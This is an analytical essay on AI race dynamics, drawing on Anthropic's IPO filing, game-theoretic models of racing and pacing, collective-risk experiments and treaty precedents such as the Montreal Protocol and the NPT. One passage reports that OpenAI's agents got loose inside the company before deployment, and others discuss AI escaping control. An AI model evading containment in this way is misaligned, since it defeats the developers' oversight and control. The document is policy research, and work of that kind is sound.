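When Anthropic filed for its first public sale of shares in October 2026, it warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports. According to Mills, Anthropic also acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

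Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. The company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. This points clearly to competition as the reason it won't slow down alone, although it then delayed its next model unilaterally in November. Its position may therefore allow only short delays.

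Impatient shareholders are a less convincing explanation, because Anthropic has limited their power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect most of the directors. The founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary investors could sell their shares in protest but couldn't replace the managers.

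This structure allows the company to be patient but does not require it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts say that the company has wide leeway in measuring the public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when that benefit "becomes costly". Outside investors would also struggle to enforce the trust's terms. According to Sharma, a group of them would need to hold at least 10 per cent of certain voting shares for a year before suing, and keep those shares throughout the case.

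Sharma suggests that boards should calculate what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. According to Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. As a crude estimate, a delay that kept revenue at the previous quarter's level would have cost Anthropic about $5.2 billion in sales, equal to 4 per cent of the money it had on hand. Anthropic could have survived that loss. The larger danger would be that customers moved to a competitor and stayed there, which a delay by every firm would largely prevent.

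Anthropic also warns in the filing that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Even compulsory insurance might therefore leave the public to bear some of the losses.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus. This alone doesn't show that Anthropic ignores harm to outsiders, because a prospectus is meant to inform investors. Companies also list risks to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what managers would do if safety and profit conflicted.

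## Whether a shared danger is enough to make rivals cooperate

Anthropic says it can slow down for long only if its rivals do. If every developer fears the same disaster, they might all hold back without a treaty, because a race would endanger each of them. Game theorists have worked out when such restraint should hold, and experimenters have tested how people act in similar situations when playing for real money.

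### The threat of retaliation

Two rivals who play the prisoner's dilemma once will both race. If they face the same choice every year, though, each can threaten to race for good as soon as the other does. Let T be the yearly payoff from racing alone, R the payoff when both hold back, and P the payoff when both race. With δ as the discount factor for a year's wait, each rival compares two streams of payoffs:

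> Holding back for good: R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)
>
> Racing now, then facing retaliation: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when:

> δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 2/4, or 0.5. A rival that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, and at a discount factor of 0.5 those later losses are worth 2 today, which cancels the gain. A discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to a discount rate of 100 per cent a year, so even very impatient rivals could cooperate.

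Slow detection makes cooperation harder. If one side could race for five years before the other noticed, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.87, or a discount rate of at most about 15 per cent. Dasdan adds that the punishment has to be severe enough. Even then, cooperation is possible but not certain, because two rivals who expect each other to race still have no reason to stop.

### A lead that ends the contest

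Retaliation deters a cheat only if the victim will still be able to retaliate. Suppose that a year of racing alone brings a chance w of a permanent lead, after which the winner gets T every year and the loser can do nothing about it. The condition becomes:

> δ × (1 − w) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the same payoffs and a 40 per cent chance of a permanent lead, cooperation can last only if the discount factor is at least 0.83. If that chance is above 50 per cent, no amount of patience is enough, because a more patient rival also places more value on a permanent lead.

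*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts competition over AI with fishing. Countries that overfish shrink the catch they are competing for, so the benefit of cheating shrinks each year and everyone can see the damage. A lead in AI may instead grow with time, and rivals may not see it until it is too late. Nuclear weapons are also a weak precedent, because a country can still strike back after a nuclear attack but might have no way to respond after losing a race to superintelligence.

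According to the essay, however, racing makes a developer less likely to control what it builds. Leaders who believed this would see an assurance game instead, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does. A permanent lead also looks hard to get with China so close behind. But leaders who believe a decisive lead is possible will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

### Knowing how close a rival is

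*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race with a single winner. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

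A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when:

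> s = μ / (e × n)

With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

If the teams know each other's skill, the leader needs only a margin large enough to stop the second team from competing, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent risk of disaster. The last column below shows the average over all possible leads, and the middle column covers teams that know only their own skill.

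| Teams, range of skill and enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk falls when skill varies more between teams, because cutting corners then helps a team less. Lower enmity also reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. More surprisingly, the risk in every row is lowest when teams have no information about skill levels. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to take more risk, while a team without that information can only respond to the average case.

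This complicates the case for making AI development more transparent. If outside evaluators showed Anthropic and OpenAI that they were about equally advanced, and nothing limited what either could do next, both might cut corners on safety. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team in their model can use information to detect cheating and retaliate.

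### Two firms and a moving safety line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can each choose at any moment how fast their capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). The safety line, meaning the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The danger begins only when the leading firm crosses that line, and it may grow as the firm moves further past it.

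A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability advances. Both firms can therefore profit from racing together, until a disaster permanently ends their profits. When they pace, they move along the safety line at speed g and run no risk of disaster.

Suppose that the firms start level on the safety line, each earning 1 a year, and that the disaster rate above the line is a constant λ. The value of a growing income is 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. With r as the discount rate, this gives:

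> Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
>
> Both race: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the chance of disaster works like an addition to the discount rate. Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to:

> λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger the firms avoid by slowing down together, and the right side is the growth they give up. If the danger rises as the race continues, the same test applies to the "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising danger.

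Suppose safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), α is 30 per cent a year and β is 10 per cent a year. The firms prefer joint pacing if the disaster rate is at least 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10 per cent a year. At a disaster rate of 12 per cent and a discount rate of 30 per cent, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit and racing about 4.5.

Doubling the discount rate to 60 per cent lowers those values to 2 and 1.9, but pacing remains the better option. The discount rate does not affect the ranking because the lost growth and the avoided danger both start immediately and continue at constant rates.

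### When firms race or pace

Firms that prefer joint pacing won't necessarily achieve it, because each also has to consider what its rival will do. A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 15 per cent in the example, determines whether permanent racing is stable.

| Disaster rate | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| **Below 10% a year** | Only racing |
| **10 to 15% a year** | Racing or pacing |
| **Above 15% a year** | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

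The second cutoff is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing doesn't get that benefit, so it slows down only if the danger is greater.

An agreement could help most in the middle range, where both firms would do better by pacing but may not trust each other to do it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival never slows down chooses to race, even though slowing down would earn it only about 1.5 per cent less.

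If the chance of a disaster is below 10 per cent a year, the two firms have nothing to negotiate. At 8 per cent a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 55 per cent, yet the firms would still race because they count only their own profits. A shared danger can therefore fail to restrain rivals even when they understand it perfectly and each would lose its whole business. Only an outsider, such as a government acting for the others who would be harmed, would have a reason to stop them.

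### Patience, safety research and secrecy

Faster safety research makes firms more willing to pace, because they give up less growth by staying at the safety line. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 5 and 7.5 per cent, and firms facing a disaster rate of 8 per cent would go from always racing to pacing. However, if the danger starts at zero and grows gradually as capability moves past safety, even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

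Patience matters more when danger builds up in this way, because impatient firms give less weight to the worst years of a race, which come later. It also matters when firms are already past the safety line, because they then have to pause until safety research catches up, while existing models remain dangerous. At a disaster rate of 12 per cent, firms with a 30 per cent discount rate would accept a joint pause of up to about 5.5 months, but firms with a 60 per cent rate would accept only about 2.2 months. In either case, the firms would race if safety research needed longer than they would accept. An agreement that arrives late may therefore fail even if the same firms would have accepted it earlier.

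Secrecy brings back the temptation to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A cheat can race during the lag and keep the resulting lead after its rival responds. Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive in the example:

| Disaster rate | Discount rate of 30% | Discount rate of 60% |
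|---|---|---|
| **10.5% a year** | 6 months | 2.5 months |
| **12% a year** | 29 months | 12 months |
| **14% a year** | 90 months | 38 months |

The discount rate now matters because the gains from cheating come before the costs of the race. Doubling the rate more than halves the tolerable lag in detecting cheating. Embedded evaluators, like those Amodei has invited into Anthropic, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. They would help little if the danger were below the first cutoff, where the firms race even with full information, or above the second, where pacing can survive any lag.

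Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it can prevent one. The findings differ because of what rivals can do with the information. Transparency helps when a firm can respond to cheating before the cheater wins, but it may do harm when each firm has only one decisive choice left.

### What the model leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. But in their model, a firm that falls behind earns less, though it can always race to catch up if the leader slows down. If a lead could end the contest, pacing would be harder to sustain than their cutoffs imply.

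The analysis also assumes that safety research moves at a fixed speed, so neither more money nor better AI can speed it up, whereas Plan A expresses the hope that better AI will. It assumes, too, that both firms know exactly where the safety line is and how dangerous it is to cross. In the version with secret models, a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it, although OpenAI's agents got loose inside the company before deployment.

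The example's percentages are also invented. Nobody has measured how much a frontier firm's profit depends on its rival's progress, or what disaster rate its managers expect. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting what Anthropic or OpenAI will do.

### Games with a shared loss

Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as such models predict. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total reached €120, the students kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they were likely to lose that money.

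Five of ten groups succeeded when the chance of losing the money was 90 per cent, one of ten when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent. Not paying was reasonable at a 10 per cent risk, because a student in a group where nobody paid kept €36 on average, while a student who paid a fair share of €20 kept only €20, even if the group succeeded. At a 90 per cent risk, the average for a group where nobody paid fell to €4, but half the groups still failed.

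Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, changed when the reward for success arrived and who received it. Groups of six again had €40 each and a target of €120. Each member of a successful group earned another €45, which a group that missed the target had a 90 per cent chance of losing. Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives the results:

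| Reward for success | Groups that succeeded | Average paid by a group |
|---|---|---|
| **€45 each, the next day** | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| **€45 each, seven weeks later** | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| **Oak trees that would benefit later generations** | 0 of 11 | €57 |

With so few groups, the difference between seven successes and four could easily be chance. Ordinary discounting can't explain much of the difference, since at 5 per cent a year, a seven-week wait takes only about 30 cents off the value of €45. The failure to pay for oak trees is much clearer, although one group came close with €116, according to Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*.

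In the oak-tree version of Jacquet and colleagues' experiment, the benefit was decades away and also went mostly to strangers. They describe the result as discounting between generations, but people might be just as unwilling to pay for trees that helped strangers tomorrow. The experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the benefit going to other people.

In *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) used an experiment to separate the effect of concern for later people from the effect of conflict among those deciding now. Each generation of players could take up to 60 units from a common stock. If it took more than 30, later generations got nothing. Some generations had one player and others had three, who each chose how much to take without talking to the others.

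In the first generation, 98 per cent of people deciding alone left enough for the next generation, but only 70 per cent of those in groups of three kept to their share of the limit. At that rate, all three members of a group would hold back only about a third of the time, though some players took less than their share to make up for others. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people cared about the future but doubted that the others would hold back. This supports the view that rivalry is a bigger obstacle than impatience, at least when preserving the future requires little sacrifice and the players can't communicate.

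### Known and unknown danger thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether uncertainty about a catastrophe prevents cooperation. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and a separate €20 to cover losses, and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. The students could first propose a target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

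When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups did. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and all twenty groups suffered the catastrophe, including ten that were also unsure of the size of the loss.

The incentives explain the collapse. If a group has 150 chips and needs 150, a student who withholds a €1 chip loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 every chip pays, so each student prefers to keep the €1. But the chip is worth €2 to the group, so the students again face a prisoner's dilemma.

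In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), they calculated how narrow the range of possible thresholds had to be:

> Widest range that allows cooperation = loss / (cost of a chip − its benefit to the buyer) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips

They then tested ranges on both sides of that line, reusing two sets of results from 2012:

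| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Average chips bought | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

Behaviour changed most sharply between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicts. Students facing a wide range pledged about as much as the others but contributed far less, so ambitious declarations may be a poor guide to what governments will do later.

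These games lasted one round, so students couldn't react to what the others did. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six, and gave each person $40. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

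Groups that knew the threshold paid $119 on average, and those that remained uncertain paid $101. A warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds to $84–156 raised the average to $109, but that increase could be due to chance. A warning that narrowed the range to $108–132 raised the average to $124, although some of those groups could still miss the threshold. Better evidence can therefore restore cooperation late in the game, but only if it is precise.

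### From students to governments

We can't infer from these results how often governments would cooperate. A student who loses €15 has little at stake, and a head of state has advisers, voters and years to negotiate. The players were also anonymous and could not punish or reward each other outside the game, whereas Washington and Beijing can retaliate through trade. Coordination should also be easier with only two main powers than it was with ten students.

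Governments also differ in wealth and power. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the software made three players in each group pay heavily at first while the other three paid nothing. The players who had kept their money still paid less afterward. Groups succeeded much more often when they could make pledges, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference. This result is mildly encouraging for talks between unequal countries, but the players knew the threshold.

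Cooperation on AI is also harder because a country that breaks an agreement might gain a lasting advantage over those that keep it. A student who refused to buy chips saved a few euros but gained no power over the others, so the experiments test free-riding better than they test a race.

The comparisons between treatments are more useful than the success rates. The same kind of students, with the same money, cooperated when they knew the threshold but not when they didn't. It seems reasonable to expect governments to respond to such a change in incentives too, though less predictably.

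### Whether AI has a known threshold

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could escape control, and if Rhodium Group is right about self-improvement, there is no single threshold. Each advance may therefore seem to add only a little risk, as each missing chip did in the widest range. The warning experiments suggest that tests of dangerous abilities would help if they greatly reduced the uncertainty, but today's tests do not.

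Governments could agree on a limit, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI proposes, so that everyone knows what counts as a breach. But unlike crossing the threshold in the game, slightly exceeding a legal limit wouldn't automatically cause a disaster, so other countries would have to penalize the violator.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a larger loss also allows cooperation when the threshold is more uncertain. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation would in theory have been possible even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Leaders who believed that they and their families would die in an AI disaster might therefore cooperate without knowing where the danger begins. A leader who expected to lose only an election, or a firm that expected to lose only its profits, would need to know the threshold much more precisely.

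## When binding treaties form and whether they change conduct

Governments can make legally binding agreements, which the students in those experiments could not. More than 250,000 treaties exist. But no world authority can make a country join one, so countries need a reason to join as well as a reason to comply.

### Why the most valuable treaties attract few members

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for treaties that supply a global public good. He found that a self-enforcing treaty can do little to protect a resource when many countries share it (Barrett 1994). *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) explains why with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

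Suppose that each of five countries can take a precaution. A country that takes it loses 4, but all five countries, itself included, gain 3 each. No country would act alone, because it would lose 4 to gain 3. If all five act, each gains 5 × 3 − 4 = 11.

| Countries in the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 (it doesn't act) | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 6 |
| **3** | 5 | 9 |
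| **4** | 8 | 12 |
| **5** | 11 | – |

Two of the five countries will sign. If either left, the other would stop acting too, and both would get nothing. A third country would get 6 by staying out and only 5 by joining, so it stays out. The five countries together gain 22, compared with the 55 they would have gained if all had signed.

In this model, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Suppose there are 150 countries, the benefit is 1 and the cost is 149. All 150 will sign, but each gains only 1. If the cost were 9, each country would gain 141 from full cooperation, yet only ten would sign. When the cost is low, a small group will take the precaution on its own, so the other countries can benefit without joining. Every country stays in the treaty only when a single departure would make the remaining members stop taking the precaution.

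A treaty can also attract members by requiring little of them, for example by setting a high cap on compute. Some legal scholars argue that governments nearly always keep the treaties they sign, even without penalties. Barrett assumes for the sake of argument that they always do, and gets much the same result, because a country that dislikes the duties can refuse to sign.

This pessimistic result depends on assuming that countries are identical and can only choose between acting and not acting. Other economists have found exceptions to it. Karp and Simon (2012) identify conditions under which many countries will join even when the gains are large. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, show that a small group can grow over time if its members cooperate only partially. They also find a trade-off between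 narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow ones.

The number of countries involved matters a great deal for AI agreements. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, so the United States and China might be able to do so. But the model covers only public goods and leaves out the lasting lead that a country might gain by cheating.

### Trade limits and minimum membership

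Members can change the result by penalizing countries that stay out. In the example with five countries, an outsider that joins gives up 4 and gains 3, a net loss of only 1. If the members stopped trading with outsiders and each outsider lost 2 as a result, the other three countries would join, and the total gain would rise from 22 to 55.

The threat to refuse trade with countries outside the treaty has to be believable, and carrying it out usually hurts the members too. If the threat is believable, it also does much to prevent cheating. The worst a member can do by cheating is behave like an outsider, so a penalty large enough to keep countries in the treaty is normally large enough to make them obey it.

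Many treaties also have a minimum-participation clause, which delays their start until enough countries have joined. If the treaty in the example required all five, each country would lose 11 by refusing, so all five should sign. But suppose one refused. The other four could get 8 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause. If they did, the country that refused would get 12. The clause prevents free-riding only if the others would abandon the treaty when one refuses.

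Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more members than their entry-into-force clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help countries coordinate. Help with coordination would still be useful for AI. If a treaty took effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it, neither would have to restrain itself first and hope the other followed.

### Why patience can delay a deal

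Patient rivals find it easier to keep an agreement, but Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that patience also makes it harder for them to agree on terms. A country that will live with a deal for decades has more reason to hold out for a better one.

Suppose two countries are negotiating a deal that would give each of them 6 a year on its own terms or 5 a year on the other's. Each year a country holds out, it gives up the 5 it could have had. If the other side gives in, the country gets an extra 1 every year from then on, which is worth 1/r today at a discount rate of r, or 10 at a rate of 10 per cent.

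Waiting is therefore just worthwhile if the other side gives in at a rate of 5/10, or 0.5, a year. In the slowest outcome of Fearon's model, both sides give in at that rate, which makes the combined rate 1 a year:

> Chance of a deal within a year = 1 − e^(−2 × 5 × r)

Fearon gives the result for a 10 per cent discount rate, and the same formula supplies the others:

| Discount rate | Chance of a deal within a year | Average wait |
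|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 86% | 6 months |
| **10%** | 63% | 1 year |
| **5%** | 39% | 2 years |
| **2%** | 18% | 5 years |

Countries may settle sooner, since the model also has outcomes with less delay. The delay is shorter if going without a deal does more harm, and longer if the two sides' preferred terms are further apart. Leaders would therefore have a strong reason to settle if they feared an AI disaster soon, but a strong reason not to if they cared mainly about who would dominate AI in 2060.

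Reforms that made governments more patient would therefore help them keep an AI agreement but might delay signing it by years, while the best models improve every few months. This counts against the view that short-termism is the main obstacle.

The early Cold War fits Fearon's account. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He thought the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to give in first. Serious agreements came later, on matters that each side could monitor. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which each side could detect and answer with tests of its own. By the time of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements in 1972, each side could count the other's missiles by satellite. Even then, the hardest arguments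 were about whose missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

Fearon acknowledges that nobody can measure a government's discount rate well enough to test the theory. Tingley provides some support for it, finding that a side that expects to lose bargaining strength has more reason to choose a wasteful conflict if it values the future highly. Either superpower could be in that position, because American leaders may expect their lead in AI to shrink and Chinese leaders may fear that it will become permanent.

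Governments can lower the stakes by making an agreement temporary. According to Fearon, they usually settle short-lived agreements quickly because the exact terms matter less. That supports starting with an interim deal, as Plan A proposes. In talks among many countries, a country that holds out risks being left out, which encourages it to compromise. The United States and China don't face that risk, because an AI treaty would be of little use unless both joined.

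### Binding the next government

A treaty can also help a government constrain its successors, much as debt does in Alesina and Tabellini's model. A president who wanted limits on AI to survive the next election would want strong penalties for breaking the treaty, because the next government would face them if it broke the treaty.

But a president who wants to win that election may prefer weak ones, as Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, show. In their model, the government negotiates a treaty, voters choose the next government, and the winner decides whether to comply or accept a penalty. One party finds it easy to comply and the other finds it hard, while the median voter, whose vote decides the election, is in between. Suppose that the party keen on the treaty puts the cost of complying at 2, the median voter puts it at 4 and the reluctant party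 puts it at 6:

| Penalty | Keen party | Reluctant party | Median voter would rather | Party that gains votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | Complies | Complies | Comply | Neither |
| **5** | Complies | Breaks the treaty | Comply | Keen party |
| **3** | Complies | Breaks the treaty | Break it | Reluctant party |

With a penalty of 7, voters get the same policy whoever wins, so the treaty does not affect the election. A penalty of 5 gives them a reason to choose the keen party, and a penalty of 3 gives them a reason to choose the reluctant one. Whichever party is in power can therefore design a weak treaty that helps it win. The model also predicts that politicians will promise too much and rely too heavily on new technology, instead of penalties, to make their promises believable.

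Battaglini and Harstad's 2016 version of the paper examines 31 environmental treaties and 151 countries. Democracies were more likely to sign a treaty within its first five years, after allowing for other differences between countries. The theory predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that voters in democracies can demand action on the environment. The amount a country would lose by breaking an AI treaty would therefore be a better sign of its leaders' intentions than their decision to sign.

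### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their intended effects. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, says they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 of those gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

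According to the findings Poirier and Hoffman summarise in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, treaties on trade and finance had consistently positive effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour.

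Outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as fines or expulsion was the only design choice that seemed likely to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. If the same is true of AI, evaluators inside laboratories and regular public reports would achieve little unless someone could penalize a company or country for what they revealed.

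Trade treaties may work better because members can punish each other with little harm to themselves. A country that faces an illegal tariff can respond with a tariff of its own. As *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains, human rights treaties don't create this kind of mutual exchange. If one government tortures its citizens, another can't punish it by doing the same to its own.

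The review also found that treaties with fewer negotiators tended to do better, especially those with fewer than about five countries, which is encouraging for a deal between two superpowers. The effects were larger soon after signing than later. Poirier suggests that the attention surrounding the negotiations may matter more than the legal duties that follow, in which case an AI treaty might restrain its members less as that attention faded.

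These results need caution for several reasons:

- **Selection.** Countries choose which treaties to join. Governments that already planned to behave well may sign more often, which makes treaties look effective, and repressive ones may sign to improve their image, which makes treaties look harmful. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract willing countries and also change what they do, so evidence of selection doesn't rule out a real effect.
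- **Enforcement.** Governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. Adding the same penalties to an AI treaty might then keep countries out without changing anyone's conduct.
- **Measurement.** The researchers compared outcomes as different as trade and child labour by converting each result to a z-statistic, which divides an effect by its uncertainty. A tiny effect in a large set of data can score higher than a big effect in a small one.
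- **Missing evidence.** Some treaties have had few rigorous studies, so the lack of a measured effect doesn't prove that they failed. A treaty that prevented one nuclear war in a century might show no effect at all in most years.

The review's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the comparisons by field and by type of enforcement in advance, so the researchers are less likely to have chosen them to fit the results. Still, the review provides little evidence about a treaty between two nuclear powers on a new technology, and individual cases may be more informative.

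### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out CFCs and other ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The danger was fairly close and easy to understand. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and ozone loss lets in more ultraviolet light, which causes more skin cancer. Governments signed while researchers were still confirming that CFCs had caused the hole, so agreement didn't require complete certainty.

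A few chemical companies made most of the gases and could profit from substitutes. Poorer countries had less to gain from a ban, so richer ones paid into a fund to help them switch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to this financial help, the substitutes and agreement among scientists.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting gases with countries that stayed out, which stopped companies from moving production there. Scientists can detect cheating by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

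Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, which has almost eliminated the gases most harmful to the ozone layer. But its task was easier than that record suggests. Barrett calculates that a ban was worth so much more than it cost that each industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty mainly helped by bringing in poorer countries and keeping production from moving. Few governments think slowing AI would be worthwhile if they acted alone, so supporters of an AI treaty would have to persuade far more of them.

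### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. It is the closest precedent for a single international project to build superintelligence.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Researchers blame the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, on Cold War tension, secrecy, American domestic politics and countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. According to one of the studies, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

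The Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, after the two superpowers had become able to destroy each other. Their leaders had good reason to think nuclear war could come soon. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of the superpowers, which could keep their weapons while most other countries promised not to build any. In return, those countries got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Many also had less need for a bomb of their own because the United States or the Soviet Union had promised to defend them.

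Inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a country that breaks the rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither inspections nor the threat of sanctions stopped North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than many people expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, though American protection also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb.

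The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model for keeping advanced AI from spreading to other countries than for restraining the countries that lead in it. The United States and China might readily agree to keep advanced models away from terrorists, because both would benefit and neither would have to slow down. A deal to limit their own development would have to overcome the kind of suspicion that defeated the Baruch Plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years after that plan, and governments may have less time to reach an agreement on AI.

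### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Joining seemed to require little sacrifice. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because they had little military value for a country that could rely on nuclear weapons instead. The danger from biological weapons also seemed less urgent than nuclear war.

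The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

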